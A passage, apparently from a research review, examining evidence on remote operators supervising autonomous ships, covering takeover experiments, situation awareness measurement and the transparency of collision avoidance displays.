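Cheng and colleagues tested takeovers with a virtual copy of *milliAmpere2*, a small ferry that researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. They ran the tests in the university's Shore Control Lab, which the doctoral thesis *Designing for Land-based Control of Autonomous Vessels* (2023) describes as a full-scale prototype of a remote operation centre. Half of the 32 participants were licensed navigators, and the other half regularly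 played computer games.

The ferry, 8.4 metres long and moving at 3 knots, could detect one approaching boat at 40 metres and stop to let it pass. The hazard was that stopping put it in the path of a second boat, which was approaching at about 5 knots and would hit the ferry if the participant did nothing. The participant had 20 or 60 seconds, depending on the test, so the second boat started roughly 50 or 150 metres away.

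To decide what to measure, the researchers listed the tasks of the operator and the software side by side, using the Human-System Interaction in Autonomy method from *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2020). They then recorded when participants took control and how close the boats came, and asked participants in interviews whether they had noticed the danger and had a plan.

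*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) almost certainly reports the same experiment. The number and type of participants, the monitoring periods, the number of ferries and the time limits all match, and several researchers worked on both papers. According to this paper, each participant first handled a handover, in which the automation detected the problem and passed control to the operator, and then a takeover, in which the operator had to detect the problem.

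| Factor | Conditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 60 or 20 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds; the largest effect on takeover performance |
| Number of ferries | One in light traffic or three in heavy traffic | Worse with three |
| Help from the system | Decision support or advance warning on or off | Worse without it |
| Monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
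| Background | Navigators or gamers | Neither group did better overall |

The two papers agree, but they should count as one piece of evidence. Cheng and colleagues describe the system's help as a pre-warning that the ferry can't handle the situation, while Veitch and colleagues call it a decision support system. The result supports telling the operator about a problem early, but it can't show which part of a more elaborate display would help.

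Some of the effect of time arises because Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely if it happened before the available time ran out. A participant who needed 25 seconds was therefore late in the 20-second test but on time in the 60-second test. The experiment shows that 20 seconds can be too short, which is useful for a canal ferry, but it cannot give a minimum for a cargo ship, which takes much longer to turn or stop.

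The small effect of boredom is also weaker evidence than it seems. Half an hour is short compared with a watch of several hours. Participants also had to keep monitoring the screens, and the researchers made sure they could see and hear the takeover request. The measurements therefore excluded failing to monitor the screens and missing the alarm, two errors one would expect from someone who is out of the loop.

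In the harder condition, participants supervised three ferries instead of one, but the canal also had fifteen boats instead of fewer than ten. Either change, or both, could have caused the drop in performance.

In a 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, which Saghafian and colleagues summarise, one operator handled two vessels, and the researchers varied the difficulty of the task, the time of day and the operators' experience. Difficulty had little effect, but experience mattered, unlike in Trondheim. Experienced operators reported a lower mental workload but took longer, which suggests caution. Performance was best at a medium workload. The different results could come from the different tasks. In a canal with 20 seconds to spare, a navigator's caution is of little use, and a gamer's familiarity with screens and joysticks may help more. Neither experiment establishes how much seagoing training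 a remote operator needs.

### What a Bayesian network adds

Unlike STPA, a Bayesian network can estimate how likely a late takeover is when an operator supervising three ferries has 20 seconds to act and no warning, and can work backwards from a late takeover to the conditions that most probably led to it.

Cheng and colleagues built their network from the experiment. They drew an arrow from a condition to an outcome only if the relation between them was statistically significant (p < 0.05). For example, available time, task complexity and pre-warning each had an arrow to takeover time. They estimated each probability by dividing the number of trials with a given outcome by the number of trials under the same conditions.

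These probabilities are based on few tests. Three conditions with two levels each give eight combinations. If all 32 participants contributed two tests, there would be 64 tests, or an average of eight per combination. One participant reacting a little faster would then shift a probability by 12.5 percentage points. A sample this small can also easily miss a modest effect, so a missing arrow doesn't prove that there is no effect.

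Where there are no experiments, researchers often ask experts to estimate probabilities. *A human factor analysis of remote-control failure for maritime autonomous surface ships* (2024) used questionnaires with specialists in ship operations and automation, who regarded adverse mental and cognitive states as the most threatening risks in remote operation. The Trondheim participants, by contrast, had more trouble with short deadlines than with boredom. The experts' answers are beliefs about a job that few people have done, and they may have been thinking of long watches, which the Trondheim experiment didn't test.

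### One operator and six ships

Zhang and colleagues describe a "six-ships concept" for open sea with little traffic. One operator supervises up to six ships and inspects each for about ten minutes every hour, leaving it unwatched for the other 50. The crossing encounter takes 22.5 minutes from start to closest approach, so all of it can happen while the operator is watching other ships.

If the encounter begins at a random moment in the hour, the probability that the operator doesn't look at the ship at all during a period of *w* minutes is (50 − *w*)/60, for any *w* up to 50. This gives:

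| Period without an inspection | Length | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Until a 30° turn no longer gives a mile of clearance, other ship at 10 knots | 13 minutes | 61% |
| The same, other ship at 12 knots | 18 minutes | 53% |
| Until the closest approach | 22.5 minutes | 46% |

The calculation is generous to the operator in counting even the last few seconds of an inspection as a look, but harsh in ignoring inspections made before the encounter begins, when the ships are 6.4 miles apart. An operator who inspected the ship five minutes earlier could have seen the other one at 7.8 miles and made a note to come back.

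When the software detects a hazard, it can raise an alarm, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the hourly round. In scenario 4, only the operator can detect the hazard, and the hourly inspections meant to catch it come too late more than half the time. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends heavily on how rarely the software misses a ship.

Alarms also don't help if two ships need the operator at once. If each of the six ships had one such encounter a day, at a random time, about one encounter in seven would overlap with an encounter on another of the operator's ships. Overlaps are less likely in light traffic, and a second crew could take over some of the ships, as in the Norwegian plans for fleet supervision. But that crew would also need time to understand the situation.

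The direct evidence on six ships is discouraging, though limited. Participants in the 2018 study by Man and colleagues had ordinary bridge equipment, such as radar and electronic charts. Saghafian and colleagues report that this equipment slowed the participants' decisions and made them more inclined to accept what the automation showed. It was not made for the task, so a better interface might allow one person to handle more ships. Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that current interfaces do not adequately support monitoring even one uncrewed *vessel*. Their source is Lynch and colleagues, who wrote of a single *vehicle* and cited a paper from 2013, so the claim is not good evidence about today's remote operation centres.

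The operator could avoid the long gaps by looking at each ship for one minute in every six. Each ship would still get ten minutes an hour, and none would go unwatched for more than five minutes. But the operator would have to switch ships 60 times an hour and work out the traffic around the ship again each time. One minute may be too short for that, especially if the only sign of trouble is a compass bearing that changes by half a degree.

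## Situation awareness on the bridge and ashore

An operator who turns back to a ship after several minutes has to rebuild situation awareness. In their review, Zhang and colleagues adopt the usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant things nearby, comprehension is understanding what they mean, and projection is predicting their state in the near future.

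Each level depends on the one before it. An officer who has not noticed a ship can't work out who must give way, and an officer who has misread an encounter will probably predict its outcome wrongly. The table applies the levels to the crossing encounter after ten minutes, with own ship still heading north. The last column gives examples of how the software's model of the scene could differ from the operator's understanding.

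| Level | What the operator should know | How the software's model could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A ship 3.6 miles away, on a bearing of 034°, is steering west at 12 knots. | The operator has also spotted a small wooden boat on a camera, but the boat has no AIS and its radar echo is too weak for the software to track. |
| Comprehension | The other ship is to starboard, so own ship must give way. | Fog has come down between the ships, so the crossing rule no longer applies, but the software still applies it. |
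| Projection | The ships will pass 0.71 miles apart in 12.5 minutes, or closer if the other ship is slower than measured. | The software extends the other ship's course in a straight line, while the operator knows that ferries on this route turn for the harbour here. |

### The operator, the software and the team

Engineers also apply "situation awareness" to software such as *NavEYE* (2026), which combines data from a camera, radar, AIS, satellite positioning and a gyrocompass into one picture of the traffic. Its developers tested it with data from a voyage near Zhoushan in eastern China. Zhang and colleagues use the term both ways, starting from Endsley's definition but later describing situation awareness as the way a ship's systems collect, combine and interpret sensor data. A claim that a technology improves situation awareness may therefore mean only that the software detects more ships,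 whether or not the operator learns of them.

The operator and the software can disagree even when all the equipment works. A single forward-facing camera like the one in *NavEYE*, which covers about 63° horizontally, would show about 31° to each side of the bow. In the crossing encounter, the other ship is at 034° after ten minutes, just outside the picture. The software tracks it by radar and plans to turn at 12 minutes. An operator who relies on the camera sees open water, takes the turn for a fault and may cancel it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the review by Song and colleagues found that such discrepancies increase stress and impair decisions.

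People running a ship together also need to share what they know, but only the parts that affect each other's decisions. Suppose the navigator is on board and the engineer is ashore, as on some Norwegian cargo ships. The engineer notices a fault that will limit the ship's speed, while the navigator plans to pass a ferry at full speed. Each understands their own part of the situation, but the plan is unsafe until the engineer tells the navigator about the fault.

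Sending the same data to everyone may not be enough. Saghafian and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Aylward and colleagues examined Sea Traffic Management, a set of services that ships and shore stations use to exchange information. Officers in the bridge trials and operators who monitor traffic from ashore gave conflicting feedback on the services.

### What an operator loses ashore

On the bridge, an officer feels the ship heel as it turns, hears the engine and can look all around the horizon. Lynch and colleagues expect remote operators to lack this "ship sense". Pilots of uncrewed aircraft can't feel a change in engine vibration, which makes faults harder to diagnose. A remote ship operator could similarly miss the shudder of a damaged propeller until an instrument detected it.

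Kato and Horiguchi (2022), in *Effect of perception difference between first- and third-person perspectives*, point out that remote and on-board sources of visual information differ in perspective, field of view and type of data. An officer at the bridge window sees that a ship is large and getting closer, while a remote operator may have only a symbol on a chart and a distance of 3.6 miles.

A narrow field of view is a particular handicap in collision avoidance. With the 63° camera, the other ship in the crossing encounter would come into view after about 12 minutes, three miles away. If it were travelling at 10 knots instead of 12, it would come into view only after 21 minutes, less than a mile away and about three minutes before the closest approach. The slower ship's bearing hardly changes, which makes it more dangerous and also keeps it out of view longer. A camera that the operator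 can turn would solve this only if the operator knew where to point it.

Video delay also reduces the time an operator has to respond. In the crossing encounter, the distance between the ships shrinks at up to 17 knots, so a two-second delay makes the distance shown wrong by at most 17 metres, which hardly matters at a range of several miles. In the Trondheim canal experiment, a boat approaching at 5 knots would cover about five metres in that time, more than half the length of the ferry, and the delay would use up a tenth of the 20 seconds that some participants had. An operator who steers by hand also sees the result of each correction late and may correct again too soon. Delay is therefore a bigger problem for manual control in confined water than for supervision in the open sea.

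It is uncertain how often these losses leave an operator without adequate situation awareness. Zhang and colleagues, citing Zhou and colleagues, report that remote operators are significantly more likely to lose situation awareness than people on conventional ships. That result comes from a probabilistic model, so it depends on the probabilities the modellers entered and is not a count of lapses by real operators.

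### The camera comparison at UiT

In 2024, Adnan, Wang and Perera used a bridge simulator at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, to compare radar plotting alone with radar plotting plus a camera with a limited field of view in the same encounter. In Zhang and colleagues' summary, the operator with the camera slowed down before turning sharply, which they call a more conservative but safer manoeuvre. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

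Zhang and colleagues refer to "the operator" in the singular and do not say how many people took part. If one person handled the encounter both ways, practice could explain the difference, because that person would have known what was coming the second time. Even with different people, a few runs would not be enough to separate the effect of the camera from that of personal habits.

It is also unclear from the manoeuvre whether the camera improved the operator's awareness. Slowing down is sensible when the picture is unclear, because it gives the operator longer to look. In the crossing encounter, halving own ship's speed after ten minutes would increase the closest approach from 0.71 to 1.79 miles and delay it by a minute and a half, assuming the ship slowed instantly. The operator at UiT may have slowed because the camera made the danger clearer, or because its narrow view left the operator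 with doubts that the radar had not raised. The comparison is good evidence that a different display can lead to a different manoeuvre, but very weak evidence that a narrow camera makes remote operation safer.

### Bridge equipment in a remote centre

Man, Weber and colleagues (2018) write in *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* that most research on situation awareness assumes operators are physically present where the work happens. Their experiment with six cargo ships tested what happens when operators work ashore, using unadapted bridge equipment and closed-circuit television.

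Saghafian and colleagues report that the equipment slowed participants' decisions and reduced their situation awareness. Participants found it hard to verify what the screens showed. There were no specific rules for remote monitoring, so participants interpreted safety in different ways. Saghafian and colleagues conclude that even mature bridge equipment can cause errors when people use it remotely without adaptation.

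Situation awareness can suffer ashore even when the equipment works properly. On a bridge, an officer who doubts a radar echo can look out of the window. The radar's designers could count on that check, but a remote operator using the same radar has to find another way to check. A bridge display also shows the surroundings of one ship, whose recent movements the officer already knows, while an operator with six ships has to recall a different history when switching between them.

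Man and colleagues conclude that developers should account for the setting in which operators work. That doesn't settle whether operators ashore need more or less information than an officer on the bridge.

### More information or better organised information

One remedy is to recreate the bridge ashore with panoramic cameras, sound and either virtual reality (a computer-generated scene) or augmented reality (labels added to the operator's view). Ocean Autonomy's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology with a panoramic display and spatial audio, which researchers tested with the ferry *milliAmpere1*. It reports substantially better situation awareness and a lower mental load, but it is the organisation's own news item and gives no figures. Kato and Horiguchi found a first-person view more effective than a third-person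 view for guiding a ship safely, which provides some independent support.

The opposite remedy is to show less and organise it better. Lynch and colleagues explain that overload is likely ashore because operators there need more data to make up for what they can't sense directly, and an autonomous ship has many sensors to supply it. Their review also describes a fatal 1973 accident in which an aircraft struck a seawall at Boston's Logan airport. The crew had been trying to interpret their automated flight director, an instrument that guides the pilot, and paid too little attention to altitude, heading and airspeed. The accident shows how a display meant to help can take attention from more important information, although it doesn't show how much data a ship operator can handle.

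Porathe's Quickly Getting Into the Loop Display uses a standard layout with coloured alerts and a short list of possible interventions, so that an operator can quickly understand a problem on an unfamiliar ship. Zhang and colleagues list it as a concept that experts reviewed, so no one has yet measured how much time it would save.

After trying remote supervision in the Trondheim takeover experiment, participants asked for both a wider view and more help in recognising danger. Of the 32 participants, 11 favoured 360° cameras, mainly to avoid switching between camera angles, and five wanted a large display showing all the vessels. The most common request, from 17 participants, was for better tracking based on the closest point of approach, to give earlier warnings, which save the operator from working out the danger from raw data. However, people don't always perform best with the display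 they prefer.

The right choice probably depends on the task. Someone steering a ferry through a canal needs a wide, immediate view, because a boat can appear from any side. Someone supervising six ships at sea needs to know which one requires attention and why, and six panoramic views would make that harder to see. A sketch for the Trondheim ferry project combines the approaches, with a 360° camera view beside a map that merges radar, AIS and laser measurements. Testing such a design requires measuring what the operator understands.

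### How researchers measure it

A common way to measure situation awareness is to freeze a simulation, blank the screens and ask questions. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) describes the best-known version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which has questions for each of Endsley's levels. Ten minutes into the crossing encounter, a researcher could ask where the other ship is, which ship must give way and how close they will pass if neither acts. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's data.

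This method tests knowledge directly, but it interrupts the task. A question about a ship to starboard can alert an operator who had missed it. Blanking the screens also makes it partly a memory test, so an operator who knows where to find a distance on the display but has not memorised it loses points.

In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants instead rate their own experience after the trial. Ten ratings cover the demands on their attention (*D*), the attention they had available (*S*) and their understanding of the situation (*U*). The score is

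SART = *U* − (*D* − *S*).

A participant who has missed a danger can get a high score. Suppose each item is rated from 1 to 7. An operator who has not noticed the other ship finds the watch easy and gives the three demand items a 1, the four attention items a 4 and the three understanding items a 5. The score is understanding − (demand − attention), or 15 − (3 − 16) = 28. Another operator, who has seen the ship and is working out when to turn, gives every item a 5 and scores 15 − (15 − 20) = 20. A question about the other ship's position would instead rank the second operator higher.

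Researchers can also infer awareness from performance, such as the time of a takeover or the distance at which ships pass. These measures are directly relevant to safety, but performance depends on more than awareness. An operator who understands the encounter may still turn late because the transfer of control is slow, and one who does not understand it may pass safely by turning to starboard out of habit.

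Combining methods helps explain why a result occurred. In *Analysis of Situation Awareness of Remote Ship Operator Using Simulator*, Kawashima, Itoh and colleagues adapted SAGAT by adding eye tracking and interviews to study remote operators when the remote system breaks down. An operator who looked at the radar echo but could not say which ship had to give way probably failed at comprehension, while one who never looked at the echo failed at perception.

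### Which proposals researchers have tested

The 2024 decision transparency review found that many of its 22 studies used the term "situation awareness" but few defined or discussed it. None measured how the strategy, display or technology it proposed affected the awareness of operators or systems. One of the 22, by Man and colleagues, used a questionnaire to examine participants' awareness, but it studied existing equipment rather than a new proposal.

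The gap was somewhat smaller in the field as a whole. Gregor's 2023 thesis, *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust*, compared levels of immersion in a simulated remote operation centre where participants monitored an autonomous container ship in the Arctic. It appeared eight months before the review's search ended. Zhang and colleagues list a related study by Gregor and colleagues that used SAGAT.

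Later studies have tested specific proposals. In 2024, Nishizaki and Hamanaka used SAGAT to test spoken prompts that directed beginners' attention in a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues report that the prompts improved the beginners' awareness and decisions. Petermann and colleagues (2025) tested a two-metre ring of LEDs that indicates land, shallow water, buoys and traffic in poor visibility. They report that it substantially improved awareness among twelve navigation students in a bridge simulator. They also intend the ring for remote operation centres, but results from a simulated bridge may not apply there. Another experiment, with 34 navigators, measured how a collision avoidance system's transparency affects awareness.

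The reviews disagree about a 2025 simulator study in which Madsen and colleagues tested displays of a collision avoidance system's reasoning on students and licensed navigators. Saghafian and colleagues write that the displays improved situation awareness, particularly projection. Zhang and colleagues cite the same study to support the claim that such displays do not consistently improve situation awareness. Both descriptions could be accurate if the gain was mainly in projection. Even a limited gain there would be useful, because a supervisor has to predict the outcome before deciding whether to intervene.

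Measurement on real vessels is less developed. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), five participants overrode an autonomous research vessel during a live trial in Trondheim harbour. In the interviews, they imagined being responsible for ten ferries, and the researchers sorted their answers under headings including situation awareness. Researchers can learn from these comments what people found confusing, but not whether they knew where the other boats were. SAGAT would be hard to use in such a trial because a researcher can't freeze the harbour traffic while the operator answers questions.

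## Transparency: showing what the navigation system sees, decides and plans

Transparency means showing what a system perceives, how it reasons, what it has decided and what it plans. An operator cannot predict what a ship will do next if the display doesn't show the software's plan. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes the purpose of transparency as letting a supervisor tell what the system is doing, why it is doing it and what it will do next.

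Engineers sometimes use "transparency" for two nearly opposite ideas. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) distinguish "seeing-through" from "seeing-into" transparency. An operator sees through a remote-control system when the video is so quick and lifelike that the system seems not to be there. Panoramic cameras are used in remote operation centres for this purpose. An operator sees into a system when it shows how it works. Research on collision avoidance usually uses the term in this second sense.

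*Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) uses the narrower term "AI decision transparency" for navigation and collision avoidance, whether the software only gives advice or also steers. The navigator should be able to see the reasoning behind a decision and have other manoeuvres easily available. The second requirement goes beyond disclosure, since a display could show everything about a planned turn and the operator could still need to go through a slow menu to change it.

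### A transparent system that explains nothing

Explainability depends on giving reasons that the particular user can understand and use, which full disclosure doesn't guarantee. Suppose the collision avoidance software is a small neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights. It has 20 inputs, such as the other ship's distance and speed, 64 intermediate values and three outputs (hold course, turn to starboard or turn to port). Every input feeds every intermediate value, and every intermediate value feeds every output, so the network has 20 × 64 + 64 × 3 = 1,472 weights.

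A screen that listed all the network's weights and inputs would disclose almost the whole calculation. But an officer reading one weight per second would need about 25 minutes, and by then the ships in the crossing encounter would have passed their closest point. The officer would still not know why the network selects a turn to starboard, because no single weight represents a rule or a safe distance.

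A message such as "turning 30° to starboard in two minutes, because we must give way and would otherwise pass within a mile" is far more useful, but it discloses very little. For example, it omits the other ship's measured speed, so the officer can't check whether the software has it right. A system can therefore be transparent without being explainable, or give a usable reason without showing most of its workings.

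Zhang and colleagues, citing the 2022 study by Alsos and colleagues, write that even a fully transparent AI is not necessarily explainable, because users must perceive and accept the explanation. Acceptance is a doubtful test, since an officer may accept a false explanation or reject a true one. Elsewhere in the review, they treat explainable AI and "automation transparency" as synonyms, so readers need to check which meaning a given claim relies on.

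### Four layers on a radar screen

Van de Merwe and colleagues used a model from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) to organise what a system should disclose. The model divides information processing into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) describes four corresponding layers of disclosure: perceived information, internal reasoning, decisions and planned actions. The content of the layers came from an analysis of navigators' tasks. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, bases that analysis on observations and interviews with 11 navigators.

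The radar mock-ups in *Operationalising Automation Transparency* add the layers in reverse order. Van de Merwe and colleagues reason that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and then how it reached its decision.

The minimum version of the display shows the system's decisions and planned actions together. It draws the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes in three six-minute steps. The letters "GW" mean that the system plans to give way, and a panel lists the current and next actions, including speed. In the example of a head-on encounter, the system is about to turn 12° to starboard. An officer might think that turn is too small for the other ship to notice, but can only object in time if the display shows the plan.

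A fuller version adds the system's reasoning. It shows the ship on a collision course in red and another ship that affected the choice of manoeuvre in orange. Labels give the type of encounter and the type of ship. A marker around own ship shows where it can manoeuvre in the next six minutes, and tables list the factors behind the choice of a safe speed. The complete version also shows what the system perceives, with a green circle around every detected ship, an initial classification of each one and the state of the sensors.

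The table applies the layers to the crossing encounter after ten minutes, when own ship is still heading north. The columns show the three possibilities that an observer can't distinguish by her movement alone. The limits for a safe passing distance are assumptions.

| Layer | Turn planned after 12 minutes | 0.71 miles accepted as enough | Other ship not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned actions | Track runs north for 0.4 miles, then bends 30° to starboard | Straight track | Straight track |
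| Decisions | "GW" | No "GW" | No "GW" |
| Reasoning | Other ship in red, with the label for a crossing; 0.71 miles is below the limit of 1 mile | Other ship not in red; 0.71 miles is above the limit of 0.5 | No entry for the other ship |
| Perceived information | Circle round the other ship; 3.6 miles away on a bearing of 034°, steering west at 12 knots | The same | No circle, even if a radar echo is visible |

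The minimum version shows the same planned turn whether the software has accepted a distance of 0.71 miles or failed to detect the other ship. The reasoning layer distinguishes these cases only if it also lists ships the software classifies as harmless. The circles distinguish them reliably, but they are in the layer that van de Merwe and colleagues would add last. Starting with decisions makes sense when the software has detected everything, but a plain mark on every detected ship would be a better minimum for catching a missed one.

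Even then, the operator has to notice that a ship lacks a mark, which requires another view of the same water, such as a camera image or the raw radar echo. If the software and the operator depend on the same sensor and that sensor misses the ship, even the most transparent display will not show the ship.

Two navigators, with 5 and 19 years' experience, reviewed the mock-ups in five traffic situations, including crossings. They described aloud how they thought the system would resolve each conflict, and van de Merwe and colleagues used their comments to revise the design. The workshop could reveal confusing symbols, but it didn't measure whether the layers improved anyone's understanding of the traffic.

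### Colours, boxes and planned routes

The 2024 decision transparency review describes three visual techniques that researchers have proposed for collision avoidance: colour coding, boxes around detected ships and a display of the planned route. Each covers only part of the four layers.

Ożoga and Montewka (2018) proposed overlaying the radar or electronic chart with five colours, from no hazard to extreme danger, based on both CPA and TCPA. An officer can read a colour faster than two numbers, but can't tell which number produced it. Suppose the display changes from yellow to orange when the predicted passing distance is under a mile and the TCPA falls below 15 minutes. In the crossing encounter this happens after 7.5 minutes, although neither ship has altered course or speed. The operator could easily think that the other ship had manoeuvred. Orange would also cover predicted distances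 of both 0.71 and 0.13 miles.

Pietrzykowski and colleagues (2017) instead coloured sectors to show which headings are safe. The headings marked safe depend on how "safe" is defined. If it meant only a passing distance of at least one mile, then after ten minutes the sectors would mark any starboard turn of 10° or more as safe. They would also mark a 60° turn to port as safe, because it gives a passing distance of 1.16 miles (again assuming an instant turn without loss of speed). But that turn would take own ship across the other ship's bow, which Rule 15 requires own ship to avoid if possible.

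Colours also mean different things in different designs. Van de Merwe and colleagues use red for the ship with the highest risk of collision. In a 2013 system by Abu-Tair and Naeem, red question marks show objects outside the camera's field of view, whose positions the software predicts from earlier sightings. An operator who worked with both systems could mistake an old sighting for an immediate danger.

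A box round a ship on a camera image shows that the software has detected something there, but not how it has classified the object or whether it has identified a risk. For example, own ship normally keeps its course and speed when a vessel under engine power approaches from port, but must give way if that vessel is fishing with gear that restricts its movement. The same box would appear in both cases, so an operator couldn't tell from it whether the software had applied the right rule.

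The planned route shows most directly what the ship will do. NAVDEC, the decision support system for ordinary sea-going ships, draws its recommended manoeuvre as a route to the next waypoint. But the route does not show the reason for the manoeuvre or the margin for error. In the crossing encounter, a 30° turn to starboard after 12 minutes gives a passing distance of 1.45 miles if the other ship is making 12 knots but only 1.09 miles if it is making 10, although the line on the chart is the same in both cases.

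Combining the techniques fills some of these gaps. An operator can learn much more from a red mark, a ship type and a planned track together than from any one of them. But the operator also has more to read, and only experiments can show whether the extra information is worth the effort.

### Seventeen experiments from other industries

Van de Merwe and colleagues searched for such experiments in safety-critical work of all kinds, published between 2000 and January 2021. They found 1,714 records, removed 139 duplicates, read 59 papers in full and kept 17. Nine came from military research, and the others concerned cars, civil defence, civil aviation, nuclear power and robotics. None dealt with merchant shipping, although some military experiments included unmanned boats.

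All 17 compared less transparent systems with more transparent ones. The results depended on what participants had to do:

| Task | Papers | Situation awareness | Mental workload | Performance |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Judge the system's proposals | 6 | One measurement, with mixed results | No change | Mostly better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones; response times varied |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower or unchanged; higher in one | Mostly better, with one clear exception |
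| Only monitor | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

An officer who receives a recommended manoeuvre has a task like the one in the first row. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants choose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. The software was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants performed better as the transparency level rose, and their workload and response times did not increase.

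The exception in the second row comes from a control-room study by Skraaning and Jamieson, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. In the first two of its three experiments, displays of what individual automated components were doing helped licensed nuclear operators. In the third, the automation ran the start-up procedure for the whole plant and reported its activities on separate screens. Operators with these screens detected fewer process deviations and checked information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the extra screens drew their attention away.

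This failed case resembles an autonomous ship more closely than the successful ones, because the automation controlled the whole operation while people supervised. The result suggests that information about the software belongs on the radar or chart the operator already uses. But the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how operators saw what it was doing, so it doesn't establish that separate screens caused the problem.

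The evidence has other limits. Twelve of the 17 papers used students or other people without professional experience of the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Only nine papers measured situation awareness, and one of those found a benefit with SAGAT's direct questions but not with SART's self-ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues also found the statistical reporting too uneven for a proper quantitative comparison. They call the effect of transparency "promising", and these results support little more than that.

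### Thirty-four navigators and sixteen traffic situations

In a later experiment, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, the same researchers (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret what an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system was showing them. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, with two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency. The transparency levels differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs the navigators could see.

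Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display showed its reasoning. Complex traffic reduced awareness, raised workload and lengthened the time to understand, whatever the level of transparency. The exception was comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Transparency cancelled the harm from complexity at this level, so navigators understood the system's reasoning better even in complex traffic.

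The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning layer delays a navigator by one second or twenty, a difference that would matter a great deal close to another ship.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* includes this experiment as the last of its five studies, so the two works are one piece of evidence. Its summary reports effects on situation awareness and task performance, but not on mental workload. The only performance effect of transparency in the abstract of the experiment's paper is slower comprehension, so "effects on task performance" does not necessarily mean that navigators did better.

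The experiment is stronger than most of the 17 earlier ones because its participants were navigators working on a navigation problem. However, it tested their understanding of the system more than their ability to supervise ships, which would involve watching several for an hour and deciding when to take over.

The traffic situations were also simpler than real traffic can be. In the 70 that van de Merwe and colleagues had prepared for the experiment, own ship was never in conflict with more than one ship at a time, and there was no bad weather or technical failure. If the final 16 had the same limits, the experiment couldn't show whether information about the sensors helps when a sensor fails.

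### What navigators ask to see

Madsen and colleagues instead gave navigators very little information and asked what was missing. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, imagined they were responsible for eight ships from a remote operation centre. When a ship needed attention, they went to its simulated bridge, where they had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre. A chart display showed a proposed route, which the ship would follow unless they intervened.

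An experienced navigator, not an AI, had drawn the proposed routes, although the students didn't know this. In four of the eight scenarios, the navigator deliberately chose a poor route. These routes would not have caused a collision, but a better manoeuvre was available.

Afterwards, the students marked their answers on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100%. The mean rating was 59% for how easily they understood the way the system arrived at its proposals. It was 40% for understanding how the system built its own picture of the traffic, with individual answers from 11% to 69%. They rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87%.

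Showing a route alone may not be enough to make the system's plan clear. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the students thought the proposed route turned to port and passed ahead of both. It would actually have taken own ship behind the first and then to port, to leave more room for the second. The line on the chart didn't show where the other ships would be when own ship reached each part of the route. Five of the seven students said the proposals were much harder to understand when the system had to consider more than one ship.

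All seven students asked for a trial function that would fast-forward the situation to show the outcome. In the crossing encounter, it would have shown the ships 1.45 miles apart after nearly 20 minutes if own ship made the planned turn, and 0.71 miles apart after 22.5 minutes if nobody acted. It would also have cleared up the misunderstanding about the two ships. Four students wanted to know which COLREGs rule the system had applied and the reasons for the manoeuvre. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority.

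These are requests from seven students, not measured benefits. The 2024 decision transparency review overstates the evidence when it reports that showing the route improved participants' understanding of the system's intentions. Every student saw the route in every scenario, so there was nothing to compare it with.

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) built several of these ideas into layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. This is the simulator study whose effect on situation awareness the reviews describe differently. In SAGAT tests, the layers did not improve awareness equally at every level. Participants preferred the layers that support projection, which fits the earlier requests for a trial function, but also tended to make more passive decisions.

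Letting the software continue may be the right decision if its plan is good, since a needless takeover can make matters worse. But it is dangerous if the plan is bad and the operator doesn't intervene because the display makes it look convincing. A test therefore needs to include some bad plans and count how often operators reject them. *Transparent systems, opaque results* studies a related problem, compliance with wrong advice, using a collision avoidance task.

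The experiments on ships are also not fully independent of one another. Van de Merwe co-authored the 2025 study, and both sets of researchers work mainly in Norway. A replication by an unconnected group would increase confidence in the findings more than another variation on the same displays would.

### When more detail stops helping

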